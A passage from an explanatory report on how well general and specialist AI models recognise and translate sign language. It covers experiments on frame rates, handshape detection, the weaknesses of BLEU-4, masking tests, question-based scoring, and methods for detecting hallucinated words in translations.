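Giving the models more frames mostly doesn't help, so thin sampling is not the whole problem. When Zhao and colleagues went from two frames per second to ten, GPT-5's score rose from 53.4% to 56.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 48%, and GPT-4o's fell from 31.3% to 28.4%. Javorek and colleagues found the same pattern on ASL. GPT-5 named 15.6% of the signs with eight frames per clip and 12.0% with 64, while Gemini 2.5 Pro barely moved, from 23.7% to 24.4%. GPT-5 also did better with one dictionary illustration than with some forty frames of video, perhaps because the illustrator had already picked out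 the moments that matter.

So at one or two frames per second the model never receives some of the information, and at ten it receives most of it but uses it poorly. Results for the signs that depend most on movement support this. In what Zhao and colleagues call air-writing, the signer traces a character or symbol in the air with a finger, such as the jagged line for lightning in "lightning rod". No single frame contains the shape, so a model has to assemble it from the fingertip's positions over time. GPT-5 got 96.8% of these signs right from written descriptions, well above its average for text, but 46.9% from video at ten frames per second, well below its average for video.

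More reasoning about the frames doesn't make up the difference either. On the denser video, GPT-5 scored 53.1% at low reasoning effort, 56.7% at medium and 54.0% at high.

Specialist systems get far more from ordinary frame rates. In *Towards Compact Sign Language Translation*, Chen and Tsai (2026) trained a small translation model on pose landmarks at 24 frames per second and again at 12. Its BLEU-4 score on How2Sign fell only from 10.06 to 9.53. Both scores are low, so the comparison may not pick up the loss of fine detail such as fingerspelling. Still, it suggests that 12 frames per second is enough for a specialist model, at least at that level of quality. Gemini's default is 1 frame per second, as the table above shows.

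### Detecting the form and knowing the meaning

A model can fail on a sign because it doesn't detect what the hands did, or because it detects the form correctly but doesn't identify its meaning. Most scores combine these two failures, but Keleş and colleagues measured them separately.

For each of the 96 signs, a model had to classify the handshape (seven categories), the place (five), the shape of the movement (four), whether the movement repeats, and whether the sign uses one hand or two and, if two, whether they do the same thing. Blind guessing would average about 29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 72.5% and GPT-5.4 got 71.9%, using eight frames from each clip of about 2.4 seconds. Four hearing students who did not sign averaged 79%, each judging a quarter of the signs. The models did best on where the sign is made and how many hands it takes, and worst on handshape and the path of the movement.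 Two handshapes may differ by only one finger, which is a smaller visual difference than whether a hand is against the face. Only models from the closed commercial developers got more than half of the handshapes right. Deaf children also master place before handshape, though the reasons may differ.

On form, the best models come fairly close to a person who doesn't sign, but they fall further behind on meaning. When choosing from all 96 meanings, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 28 signs correctly and the hearing students identified 40. A deaf signer of Turkish Sign Language identified 57, even though the signs were Dutch.

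In this second task, none of the people knew the Dutch signs, so they had to guess from resemblance, as most of the models presumably did. The signs that most models got right were TELEPHONE, PISTOL and TO-WRING, which look enough like what they mean that someone who knows no sign language could guess them. A third of the signs bear little resemblance to their meanings, and a model has to know signs like these to identify them.

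Keleş and colleagues also found that, across the 17 models, those better at detecting form tended to be better at inferring meaning (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order). They take this as evidence that detecting form helps models infer meaning. That is plausible, but the correlation could also arise if larger, newer models were better at everything.

Keleş and colleagues also had the models rate how closely each sign resembles its meaning. People give higher ratings to signs that act something out, such as brushing one's teeth, than to signs that show an object's shape, such as a butterfly's wings. Most of the open models did the reverse. Keleş and colleagues link this to vision models' known tendency to rely on what is visible in a still image more than on movement. The closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, showed little preference. The set has only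 16 signs that show an object's shape and 31 that act something out.

Javorek and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on clips of 300 ASL signs, with and without the list of sign names in the prompt. When told only that the clips showed ASL, the model named 23.9% of the signs correctly, and about half of its answers were not among the 300. With all 300 names in the prompt, it reached 32.3%. Part of the failure was therefore in finding the right label, but the model still got about two thirds of the clips wrong when given the labels. A classifier trained on the collection gets 90%.

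The list helped a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-32B, very little. It answered ABOUT, the first word in the alphabetical list, for 457 of the 668 clips. When Javorek and colleagues reversed the list, its most common answers became YOUR and YOU, which now came first. Its accuracy rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, and most of its answers depended on the order of the words in the prompt rather than on the video.

In a yes/no version of the test, the model got a clip and had to decide whether it showed a particular sign, so chance was 50%. It was given either the sign's name or an online ASL dictionary's description of how to make it. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 55% of the time with the name and 68% with the description. The same model could hardly name any signs, so it must detect something of their form without knowing which words go with them.

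Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained from descriptions, although Javorek and colleagues report a slight loss in F1. This measure combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true matches the model found, and it gives no credit for a correct "no". Given only the name, Gemini answered "yes" to 71% of the clips, though only half were matches. It found nearly all the true matches but also accepted 236 false ones. With a description, the false matches fell to 42, and the share of correct answers rose from 73% to 80%. Descriptions therefore make Gemini much more useful for checking a translation, since a "yes" is weak evidence when a model agrees with most suggestions.

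These results point to more than one cause. In the "laptop" example, Gemini predicted roughly what the sign should look like but failed to detect that the signer was making it. Qwen mostly lacked the vocabulary. The best models in 2026 probably have both problems. They probably detect form about as well as an attentive person who doesn't sign and have learned some of the signs in the dictionary, which would not be enough for a person to interpret a conversation.

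A model may detect and name a sign correctly and still not understand it. *SafeGesture* (2026) tests models on hand gestures, not signs, by having them judge what a gesture means for safety in a described situation. GPT-4o recognised the gesture 98.4% of the time but judged its meaning for safety correctly 53.3% of the time, which is worse than a method that ignores the image. These gestures presumably appear often in ordinary images and text. The meaning of a sign in a sentence depends at least as much on context, and far fewer examples of signs in sentences exist.

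### Training a general model on signing

A developer could try to supply what a general model lacks by training it on translated signing. In *Can Small Vision–Language Models Perform Sign Language Translation?*, Chowdhury and Sanyal (2026) did this with models of three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used one collection of German Sign Language, two of ASL and one of Indian Sign Language. They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained the layer that connects it to the language model, along with small additions to the language model. They concluded that the approach has limits for signing that it does not have for other tasks.

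Nguyen Doan used much the same method but started from SHuBERT, an encoder already trained on ASL video, whereas a general model's encoder is trained mainly on ordinary images. If such an encoder gives two handshapes nearly the same representation, the model cannot learn to tell them apart by training its later parts. That would explain a limit of this kind, but Chowdhury and Sanyal also report that the datasets are unbalanced, which could produce poor translations with any encoder.

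### The newest models

Nobody appears to have published signing scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5 by early December 2026. The most recent general-purpose models tested above are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the models that led CNSL-bench and WLASL300 are older. Their scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do, because some new versions have improved a lot and others not at all. On CNSL-bench videos at two frames per second, GPT-4o scored 31.3% and GPT-5 scored 53.4%. On the Dutch signs, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 17 meanings right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 28, while GPT-5 got 15 and GPT-5.4 got 14.

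*Claude Fable 5.1*, AWS's page for the model, lists images as a supported input and video as an unsupported one, so a user with a signed clip would have to cut it into stills first. At ten frames per second, a 13-second sentence comes to 130 images. A user who sent only a dozen would be close to Gemini's default frame rate.

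## What do the standard scores measure?

BLEU-4 and BLEURT compare a system's output with reference translations and don't use the video. A system can gain points by translating the signing more accurately or by writing text that resembles the references for some other reason. Rival systems often differ by only two or three points, so it matters how much of a score comes from accurate translation.

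### BLEU-4 by hand

BLEU-4 combines four fractions: p1 is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and p2, p3 and p4 are the shares for runs of two, three and four words. A run counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". The formula is:

BLEU-4 = 100 × B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

B is a length factor. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to match the reference.

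Suppose the reference translation of a weather forecast is "Tomorrow it will rain in the north and stay dry in the south." One system writes "Tomorrow it will rain in the south and stay dry in the north", which is fluent but wrong. Another writes "Expect rain in the north tomorrow, while the south stays dry", which is correct.

| | Fluent but wrong | Right but reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 13 of 13 | 8 of 11 |
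| Runs of two | 11 of 12 | 4 of 10 |
| Runs of three | 9 of 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Runs of four | 5 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Length factor B | 1 | 0.83 |
| BLEU-4 | 78.3 | 25.0 |

For the wrong forecast, the four fractions multiply to 0.375, and the fourth root of that is 0.783. This is high because swapping two words leaves most of the short runs of words intact. For the right forecast, the fractions multiply to 0.0081, and the fourth root is 0.300, which the length factor reduces by a sixth.

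If the second system had written "up north" instead of "in the north", its sentence would have had no matching run of four words and scored 0. According to the documentation of NLTK, a language-processing library, the whole product is zero if any fraction is zero. Researchers soften this by adding up the matches over the entire test set before they compute the fractions. Rewording still lowers the score a lot, as the deaf translator's low BLEU score on FLEURS-ASL showed.

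### Scores without hands or face

In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) damaged the video and scored the translations again to find out how much of a BLEU-4 score depends on the signing. They used six published systems and two collections, PHOENIX and CSL-Daily. Five of the systems (GFSLT-VLP, FLA-LLM, CiCo, SignCL and C2RL) are gloss-free, and the sixth, SingleStream, learned from glosses as well as translations. They ran released versions of all six and scored the output with one program.

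In some runs the researchers covered the hands, the face or both in every frame. In others they shuffled the frames of each clip or replaced the visual information with noise. For the gloss-free systems, they overwrote the encoder's output with random numbers of the same average and spread, so the decoder received a sequence of the usual length with no visual information. SingleStream had no equivalent point, so they randomised the pixels of its video instead. A system's score on noise is its noise floor, the score it can reach with no information from the signer. No system scored more than 1.2 BLEU-4 points on noise, compared with 21.1 to 23.6 on intact PHOENIX clips.

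Masking the hands lowered scores far less than noise did. On PHOENIX, GFSLT-VLP kept 80% of its BLEU-4 score with both hands masked, CiCo 81% and SignCL 83%. With the face masked, all six systems kept 53% to 68% of their scores. With both hands and face masked, the gloss-free systems still averaged 7.3 points, about a third of their normal score. On unaltered video, the best and worst of the six systems are only 2.5 points apart, so a small lead in BLEU-4 is poor evidence that one system understands signing better than another.

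The masks leave the arms, the shoulders and the timing visible, so Ranum and colleagues go too far in describing the 7.3 points as what a model scores "while reading none of the signing". The masks also follow the outline of the hand, so their shape can reveal the handshape. When the team repeated the test with rectangular boxes, the systems lost roughly ten more percentage points, but the overall pattern did not change.

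The systems do much worse on noise than on a masked signer, which is also evidence that their score with the signer masked does not come from the language prior alone. More likely, the models use coarse cues in the video to choose among familiar sentences. PHOENIX makes this easy because it contains only weather forecasts, and all but 59 of the 1,001 different words in its test references also occur in the training text. The noise floor may somewhat underestimate the score possible from the prior alone, though, because random numbers are unlike the decoder's training inputs and may disrupt it as well as deprive it of information.

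### Why would the face matter more than the hands?

Signers often mouth words of the spoken language, and a translation model can learn to use the lips. This may explain why a model can lose more from a covered face than from covered hands. *SignMouth (2025)* found that adding mouthing to a translation system for PHOENIX helped with time expressions such as "Montag und Dienstag" (Monday and Tuesday) and with small words such as "dann" (then). Mouthing alone gave translations that drifted away from the meaning. Small words make up much of a BLEU-4 score, so covering the lips would lower it substantially.

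Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. *Including Facial Expressions in Contextual Embeddings for Sign Language Generation* (2022) describes a model that translated PHOENIX from pose data. It scored 11.32 BLEU-4 with the hands and upper body alone, and 10.61 when the input included facial features. But those features were coded facial muscle movements and tracked points on the face, which may record mouthing too crudely to be useful, whereas the systems that Ranum and colleagues tested work from the image itself.

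The face also identifies the signer, and blanking it may disrupt an image encoder more than blanking the hands does. Covering the mouth and the eyebrows separately, as *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* does for ASL, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Points for small words

Ranum and colleagues also calculated how much of the BLEU-4 score comes from each part of speech. They counted each matching run as one unit and split it equally among its words, so a match on "in the north" gives each word a third. They then added up the shares for each part of speech and divided the score in proportion. Averaged over the six systems, 37% of BLEU-4 came from function words such as prepositions, articles, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. By the same method, the six function words in the wrong forecast above ("will", "and", and two each of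 "in" and "the") account for 49% of its 78.3 points.

Sign languages have few direct equivalents for many of these words. The PHOENIX test glosses contain 57 prepositions and similar words, while the German references contain 1,155. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because signers often use a location in space where German uses a preposition, and glosses don't record locations. Ranum and colleagues count pronouns as content words, since a signer has to point at somebody to produce one. Counting them as function words would raise the share of function words to 42% on PHOENIX and 50% on CSL-Daily.

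When given noise as input, the systems still produced 69% as many correct function words as usual on PHOENIX and 78% on CSL-Daily, but only 7% to 16% as many correct content words. The team concludes that a system could gain about eight BLEU-4 points on PHOENIX by only improving its German. The noise results suggest that the gain would be smaller, since the systems scored at most 1.2 points while still producing most of their usual correct function words. Function words add little to the score unless they appear next to the right content words. A better language model could still raise the score without reading the signing any better, by arranging function words more naturally around content words that the system had already recovered from the video.

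*Sign Language Translation from Instructional Videos* (2023) had already addressed this problem by proposing to delete articles, prepositions, pronouns and other frequent words before computing BLEU, which substantially lowered most scores on How2Sign. The drawbacks are that the score then ignores pronouns and that 40% of the test sentences are left with fewer than three words.

### Scoring by questions

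Ranum and colleagues propose scoring translations with questions about their content, as SLU-2K does. In their version one open model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-32B, does every step:

1. It splits the reference into units of content, such as a person, an action, an amount, a time, a place or a negation.
2. For each unit it writes multiple-choice questions. Each has the correct answer, four plausible wrong ones and a sixth option, "not stated".
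3. It checks the questions and discards any that it cannot answer from the reference, any that it answers correctly with no text at all, and any for which the reference supports more than one option.
4. It answers the remaining questions from the system's translation alone. The score is the percentage it gets right.

In one PHOENIX reference, a few cloud fields are coming. The model generates a question about how many, with wrong options that include "many", "several" and "one". About 5,900 of 10,000 candidate questions for PHOENIX passed the checks, leaving roughly nine per sentence. These questions cover 89% of the content words in the references.

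For the invented forecast, asking where it will rain would distinguish the two translations, because the reworded one says the north and the wrong one says the south. Asking when it will rain would not, because both say tomorrow. The wrong translation would therefore lose some points but not all.

The team validated the score on written text, where human judgements already exist. One test used several correct translations of the same sentence, which should all score alike and far above unrelated sentences. The team divided the score gap between correct and unrelated sentences by the variation in scores among the correct ones. BLEU-4 got 2.1 and the question score 12.5 on one collection, and 3.1 and 23.0 on another. The question score also correlated more closely with human ratings of paraphrases (0.55 compared with 0.28).

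A harder test used pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, like the two forecasts about north and south. Some pairs have the same meaning and others don't. A score that doesn't separate the two kinds of pair gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. BLEU-4 got 0.61 and the question score got 0.83. English sentences with a changed meaning still got 55.7% on the question score, compared with 95.4% for true paraphrases, because only one or two facts in each had changed.

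The question score matched human rankings of text translation systems at least as well as BLEU-4 in nearly every year from 2011 to 2024, but the margins of error mostly overlap. Only one person checked the questions themselves, judging 200 of them and finding 96% usable. That person also answered 50 questions from real sign language translations and agreed with the language model on 46. On the other four, the person chose "not stated" and the model gave an answer, so the score is probably a little too high. Nobody compared the question scores with the judgement of signers who had watched the video.

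### What the question score changes

Scoring the systems with questions instead of BLEU-4 changes the masking results. The table gives the range across the six systems, as a percentage of each system's score on intact video.

| Damage to the video | PHOENIX | CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Hands masked | 64–80% | 4–16% |
| Face masked | 62–70% | 40–68% |
| Frames shuffled | 20–33% | 12–45% |
| Noise | 8–15% | 1–6% |

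On PHOENIX, the hands and the face now matter about equally, which fits the idea that much of the face's contribution to BLEU-4 was in small words and phrasing. On CSL-Daily, the hands matter far more. The systems have the same designs on both datasets, so the dependence on the face must come largely from PHOENIX.

Masking both the hands and the face on PHOENIX leaves only 16% to 35%, much less than masking either one alone. Ranum and colleagues doubt that systems which keep most of their content without the hands base their translations on the signing. They suspect the narrow subject matter explains the result, and it probably does in part. But the steep drop when both are masked suggests that the hands and the lips carry some of the same information, so a system can use one when it loses the other. A model that reads "Montag" from the lips is using the signing, though it will do poorly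 with a signer who doesn't mouth.

The team also writes that the systems depend less on the order of the frames than on the hands or the face. The PHOENIX figures contradict this, since shuffling the frames does more damage than masking the hands or the face. On CSL-Daily, shuffling does more damage than masking the face but less than masking the hands.

The largest change concerns the system that learned from glosses.

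| System | PHOENIX, BLEU-4 | PHOENIX, questions | CSL-Daily, BLEU-4 | CSL-Daily, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleStream (glosses) | 23.5 | 65.5% | 28.2 | 61.6% |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2% | 12.0 | 27.1% |
| FLA-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0% | 16.9 | 41.2% |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8% | 10.9 | 21.2% |
| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 53.5% | 10.9 | 22.7% |
| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6% | 7.0 | 11.6% |

On PHOENIX, SingleStream is a tenth of a point behind CiCo on BLEU-4 but 9.3 points ahead on the question score. The five gloss-free systems are within 3.6 points of one another, too close to rank given a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. On CSL-Daily, SingleStream has a large lead even on BLEU-4, and both scores rank the six systems in the same order.

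The 9.3 points are decent evidence that SingleStream preserves more of the content of weather forecasts. They are weaker evidence that glosses are the reason, because only one system in the comparison used them. The team also took the five gloss-free systems from an earlier project that had standardized them, but got SingleStream from its own developers. Some of the gloss-free versions score well below their published results. C2RL has the largest gap, with 7.0 BLEU-4 on CSL-Daily compared with a published 21.6. These low scores may explain part of the 20-point lead on CSL-Daily.

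Faults in the reference also affect the question score. If the reference omits something the signer expressed, no question covers it. A translation can also add an invented detail without lowering its score, as long as the questions can still be answered from it.

The questions may also miss some of the grammar described earlier, because they concentrate on nouns, numbers and adjectives and mostly skip conjunctions. A translation that lost the "if" from the sentence about Maya and John could still support correct answers to nearly every question about who, what and how. It would lose points only if a question asked whether the crash was certain.

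The score also depends on the language model. Repeating the whole procedure ten times with the same model moved a system's result by at most about a third of a point, so chance variation is small. A different model might write different questions and answer them more or less generously. Researchers could then compare scores only if they used the same model and, ideally, the same questions.

### Rewording and invention

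Question scoring is one of several attempts to replace or supplement BLEU. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2025) compared six scores on the output of four systems for PHOENIX. BLEU, chrF and ROUGE measure overlap in wording. Of these, chrF compares short runs of characters, and ROUGE finds the longest sequence of shared words in the same order. The other three scores are BLEURT, G-Eval and GEMBA. The last two use a language model to grade the translation against the reference. G-Eval gives marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy and fluency, and GEMBA gives a single mark from 0 to 100.

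In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini reworded every translation, and the researchers scored the results against the same references.

| System | BLEU-4 before | BLEU-4 after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT (glosses) | 28.2 | 12.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 | 9.3 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 | 10.0 | 48.4 | 53.7 |
| Signformer | 14.8 | 5.7 | 42.5 | 45.2 |

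After the rewording, BLEU-4 fell by more than half for every system. The other two overlap scores fell less, and BLEURT and both language-model graders went up on average. The rewording was done without the video, so it could not have recovered anything the systems had missed. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that language models prefer text written by language models. In one case, the reference says that the north and northeast stay mostly cloudy with occasional rain, while SEM-SLT's translation says that it rains there and is mostly dry elsewhere. GEMBA gave that translation 65 and a reworded version with the same content 85. Most of the translations the researchers inspected did not gain in this way.

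The BLEURT gains ranged from 0.7 to 5.3 points, and the largest is close to SL2T's lead over the deaf translator on FLEURS-ASL. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different languages and material, but polished wording could account for a good part of a lead that size.

The second experiment tested how the scores respond to hallucination, which is fluent output that the input does not support. The language model Llama-3-70B compared each translation with its reference and labelled it as having no invented words, one or two, at least three, or almost nothing but invented words. All the scores tested fell as the invention got worse, BLEU-4 most sharply and BLEURT and GEMBA more gently. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that BLEURT and GEMBA miss small inventions when the sentence reads well. However, GEMBA gave all of the worst translations 50 or less.

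Llama assigned the labels by comparing translations with the reference, without seeing the video, so it would count a correct detail as invented if the reference left it out. The labels and scores agree partly because both depend on the reference. Detecting whether the translation model guessed a particular word requires tests that also use the video.

By these labels, 296 of the 642 translations from TwoStream-SLT, which uses glosses, had no invented words, and 24 were made almost entirely of them. For Signformer, the weakest gloss-free system, 87 had none and 177 were made almost entirely of them. This fits the 9.3-point lead that Ranum and colleagues found, but it is not independent support for glosses, because SingleStream is a reduced version of TwoStream that takes only video.

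The choice of score can also affect which system looks better. SEM-SLT scores slightly higher than SpaMo on BLEU-4, but SpaMo scores almost six points higher on BLEURT. The study had no human ratings to help determine which system translates better.

### The case for keeping BLEU

Papineni (2002) introduced BLEU and pointed out that people write the reference translations only once and that each evaluation then takes seconds. Saving time is a weaker argument for BLEU now, since Ranum and colleagues needed under 25 minutes on a single graphics card to write the questions for a test set, and two or three minutes to score each additional system. But BLEU still gives the same score every time for the same text, and no company can change that score by updating a model.

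BLEU also tracks human judgement better than its faults would suggest, at least for weak systems. In *Beyond a Single Reference* (Javorek, Železný and colleagues, 2026), six people rated 70 translations from How2Sign. The average rating was 1.45 out of 5, so most of the translations were bad. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.69. Adding five machine-written paraphrases of each reference, to give reworded translations more chances to match, raised it only to 0.70. The paraphrases helped more on the 48 translations with very low or fairly high BLEU scores, where the rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. At this level, BLEU is mainly separating translations that recovered some of the content from those that recovered none. It is less clear how well it would do on a system as good as SL2T, where the remaining errors are single nouns and tenses.

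Researchers also keep BLEU to compare new results with old ones, but Müller and colleagues found in 2022 that papers on translation from glosses had no common standard for evaluation. The published BLEU-4 score for C2RL on PHOENIX is 26.8, and Ranum and colleagues got 21.2 from the version they ran. For SingleStream the scores are 27.6 and 23.5. Both gaps are larger than the 2.5 points between the best and worst of the six systems. On CSL-Daily, BLEU-4 comes out as zero unless someone corrects the spacing, because the systems put spaces between Chinese characters and the references do not. A test set can also inflate the score if its sentences resemble the training data, as Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues (2026) found for PHOENIX in *Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation*.

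Yazdani and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting BLEURT or a language-model grader next to the overlap scores, although all of these scores are still computed without the video. BLEU-4 is most useful when one team has run both systems on the same clips with the same scoring program and the gap between their scores is large, as on CSL-Daily. On PHOENIX, the margin of error for a single system is about two points either way, and many of the improvements reported there are no bigger than that.

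## When does a model guess, and can the guess be detected?

The decoder chooses each word using the encoded video and the words it has already written. After "tomorrow it will rain in the", the language prior makes both "north" and "south" likely, and only the signing shows which is right. If the video has little influence, the decoder still writes one of them, and the sentence is just as fluent. In the extreme case, the model produces text when nobody is signing, a problem SL2T's developers had to work on.

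*Grounding or Guessing?* (Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury et al., 2025) defines hallucination in SLT as content words that the signed video does not support. In one example, the wind in a German forecast blows weakly to moderately from the southeast. A gloss-free model got the strength right but gave the direction as north to northeast. A model that learned from glosses left the direction out. A reader of the first translation would have no reason to check the direction.

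To detect such guesses, Hamidullah and colleagues change the video and measure how much the model's choice of each word depended on it.

### Three runs of the decoder

The method works as follows:

1. At each step, the decoder runs three times with the same preceding words: once with the true video, once with no video, and once with a clip that belongs to another sentence.
2. The program takes the word that the model chose with the true video and looks up its probability in all three runs. It keeps the higher of the two probabilities from the false runs. If either of them explains the word nearly as well as the true video does, the word counts as a guess.
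3. It compares that figure with the probability from the true video. The most important comparison is the log margin, the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.
4. It also measures two changes inside the model. One is the angle between the decoder's hidden state (the list of numbers it computes at that step) with the video and without it. The other is how much more attention the decoder gives to the video than to an empty input.
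5. A weighted sum combines these signals into a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each word. The weights come from fitting the scores to measured hallucination rates.
6. The sentence's score is usually the average of the least reliable tenth of its words, so that a single bad guess can pull it down.

The table shows the calculation for one word, "north" in "tomorrow it will rain in the north", using invented probabilities, angles and weights. In this example, the word score uses only two of the signals, the log margin and the angle. It is their sum minus 1.5, mapped to a value between 0 and 1 by the logistic function.

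| | "North" read from the signing | "North" guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the true video | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability with no video | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Probability with another clip | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Log margin | 2.48 | 0.29 |
| Angle between hidden states, as a share of 180° | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Word score | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The model gives "north" a probability of 0.60 in both cases, so its confidence does not distinguish them. In the second case, it would have given the word nearly as high a probability with another clip.

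A high score means that the word depended on the video, but the model may still have misread the video. SL2T's "grey" for "prey" would probably score high. A correct word can also score low. Hamidullah and colleagues found that function words depend little on the video, so the lowest-scoring tenth of a correct sentence may consist of words like "the".

### How well does the score find hallucinations?

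Hamidullah and colleagues tested the method on PHOENIX and CSL-Daily with two systems, SpaMo, which is gloss-free, and TwoStream-SLT, which uses glosses. They computed a hallucination rate for each translation and checked whether translations with low reliability had high rates. They also tried three signals that use only the model's probabilities for its text. The simplest is confidence, the probability of the chosen word.

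The table gives the AUC for detecting translations that contain any hallucination. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated translation gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column is the rank correlation between reliability and the hallucination rate, where −1 means the rate always falls as reliability rises.

| System and dataset | Reliability | Confidence | Reliability plus text signals | Correlation |
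|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaMo, CSL-Daily | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.963 | −0.68 |
| SpaMo, PHOENIX | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.940 | −0.59 |
| TwoStream-SLT, CSL-Daily | 0.803 | 0.647 | 0.865 | −0.43 |
| TwoStream-SLT, PHOENIX | 0.827 | 0.618 | 0.899 | −0.40 |

For the gloss-free system, SpaMo, reliability does no better than confidence, which takes much less computation. The paper's headline correlation of 0.72 comes from SpaMo on CSL-Daily, after the team fitted a curve that converts reliability into a predicted hallucination rate. Confidence reaches 0.71 in the same test, and another text-only signal, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible words, reaches 0.75. Reliability's real advantage is with TwoStream-SLT, where confidence is a poor predictor. This fits poorly with the paper's argument that gloss-free models most need a check on the video. But combining reliability with the text signals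 gave the best AUC in all four cases, so the three runs add some information.

The other headline figure, 97% accuracy, is much weaker than it sounds. A translation counts as hallucinated if even one of its content words is missing from the reference, and very few translations avoid that label. On CSL-Daily, the precision figures for the weakest signals imply that about 96% of TwoStream-SLT's translations are labelled hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every sentence would be about 96% accurate. Reliability is 96.3% accurate. The combined detector is better at separating hallucinated translations from the rest, with an AUC of 0.865 against 0.803 for reliability, but its accuracy is only 75%. On PHOENIX, flagging everything would be about 85% accurate by the same calculation, and reliability is 90% accurate.

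Weights fitted on one dataset worked nearly as well on the other. They transferred less well between systems, especially from TwoStream-SLT's output to SpaMo's.

The correlation also depends on which words are averaged. For TwoStream-SLT on CSL-Daily, it is −0.43 when averaging over all words. The method's main version averages only the least reliable tenth, which gives −0.24, slightly worse than confidence at −0.27.

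Hamidullah and colleagues also damaged the video on purpose and report that reliability falls as the damage grows, but their results support this only loosely. On PHOENIX, average reliability was 0.37 with 1% of the frames dropped and 0.39 with 40% dropped, while BLEU fell from 23.6 to 16.8. When they added noise to the CSL-Daily features, reliability fell from 0.41 to 0.36, mostly at the first step, while the hallucination rate kept rising, from 0.53 to 0.66. The reliability score seems better at ranking sentences from clean video than at detecting that the video has become worse.

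### The label does not use the video

The hallucination rate in all these tests is adapted from CHAIR, a metric that Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018 to count the objects an image caption mentions that are not in the image. Hamidullah and colleagues instead measure the share of content words in the output that are missing from the reference translation or occur more often in the output than in the reference. For German, a program first reduces words to their base forms, so that "ginge" and "gegangen" (both forms of "go") match.

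This has the same weakness as BLEU, because a correct word that differs from the reference counts as invented. In one of the paper's examples, the reference mentions fresher wind "im Bergland" (in the uplands) and SpaMo wrote "auf den Bergen" (on the mountains). The team calls the translation correct in its own analysis, but it contains a hallucination under the CHAIR rule. TwoStream-SLT's sentence about the wind, which omits the direction, gets a perfect score of 0 because all its words are in the reference.

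The team fitted and tested its measure of how much the model depends on the video against a label assigned without using the video. Some of the correlation probably arises because uncertain models both use the video less and choose less expected words. A firmer test would have signers watch the clips and mark the words that the video doesn't support.

Both datasets cover a narrow range of subjects, so the decoder can often predict a plausible word without the video. With videos on unrestricted subjects, most content words would be unlikely in the no-video run, so even a wrong word could have a large margin. The weights and thresholds would need refitting, and these two datasets don't show how well that would work.

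An outsider also can't run the method on a product. It requires word probabilities, access to the hidden states and attention, and the ability to rerun the decoder on a different video while keeping the beginning of the translation fixed. Someone who signs to Gboard gets only the text. Full access may not be necessary, because the log margin received the largest weight and the hidden-state signal a slightly negative one. A company could make most of the check possible by exposing word probabilities and allowing reruns, without exposing the rest of the model.

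### Do gloss-free models guess more?

Hamidullah and colleagues found that SpaMo hallucinates more than TwoStream-SLT and argue that this is because gloss-free training reduces the video's influence. Removing the video rotated SpaMo's hidden states by about 36 to 63 degrees, compared with 99 to 126 degrees for TwoStream-SLT. SpaMo's words also stayed plausible more often than TwoStream-SLT's when the clip was wrong, and SpaMo was highly confident in them.

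That fits the explanation, but the two systems differ in another way that could produce the same pattern. TwoStream-SLT mostly writes whole words, while SpaMo writes pieces of words. Once a model has written the first piece of "Oberfranken" (Upper Franconia), the rest is nearly certain whatever the video shows. Those later pieces would have high confidence and small margins even if the model had read the first piece from the signing.

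The paper also offers a formal proof that gloss-free training increases hallucination. The proof assumes that models hallucinate more when they make less use of the video, that gloss-free training reduces their use of the video, and that it affects hallucination in no other way. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the second is the point in dispute.

The team also forced each decoder to begin with words unrelated to the clip, such as "am Tag" (during the day) or "ab den" (from the). SpaMo tended to continue the phrase. In one clip, the signer says that rain and snow in the Alps will ease during the night, but SpaMo, forced to begin with "am Tag", translated this as happening during the day. Of nine published cases for each system, the team marks SpaMo as fooled in eight and TwoStream-SLT in two.

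The comparison is less even than those counts suggest, because the "am Tag" cases use different clips for the two systems. The "ab den" cases use the same three clips, and each system was fooled on two of them. The two translations that illustrate the contrast in the main text also come from different clips. TwoStream-SLT resisted the false start partly by writing broken German, adding its own sentence after the forced words.

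The question scores from Ranum and colleagues support the paper's claim, so the gloss-free systems tested so far probably do guess more. The missing glosses may not be the reason, though. *SignRAG* offers the broader explanation that a language model that already writes well can dominate training and leave the visual side under-trained. *SignRAG* first trained its sign encoder against written sentences and only then connected it to the language model. The finished system beat gloss-trained ones on every reported CSL-Daily score. These scores all measure overlap, so they don't show how much it guesses, but they suggest that glosses are only one way to get a well-trained encoder.

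### Training a model to use the video

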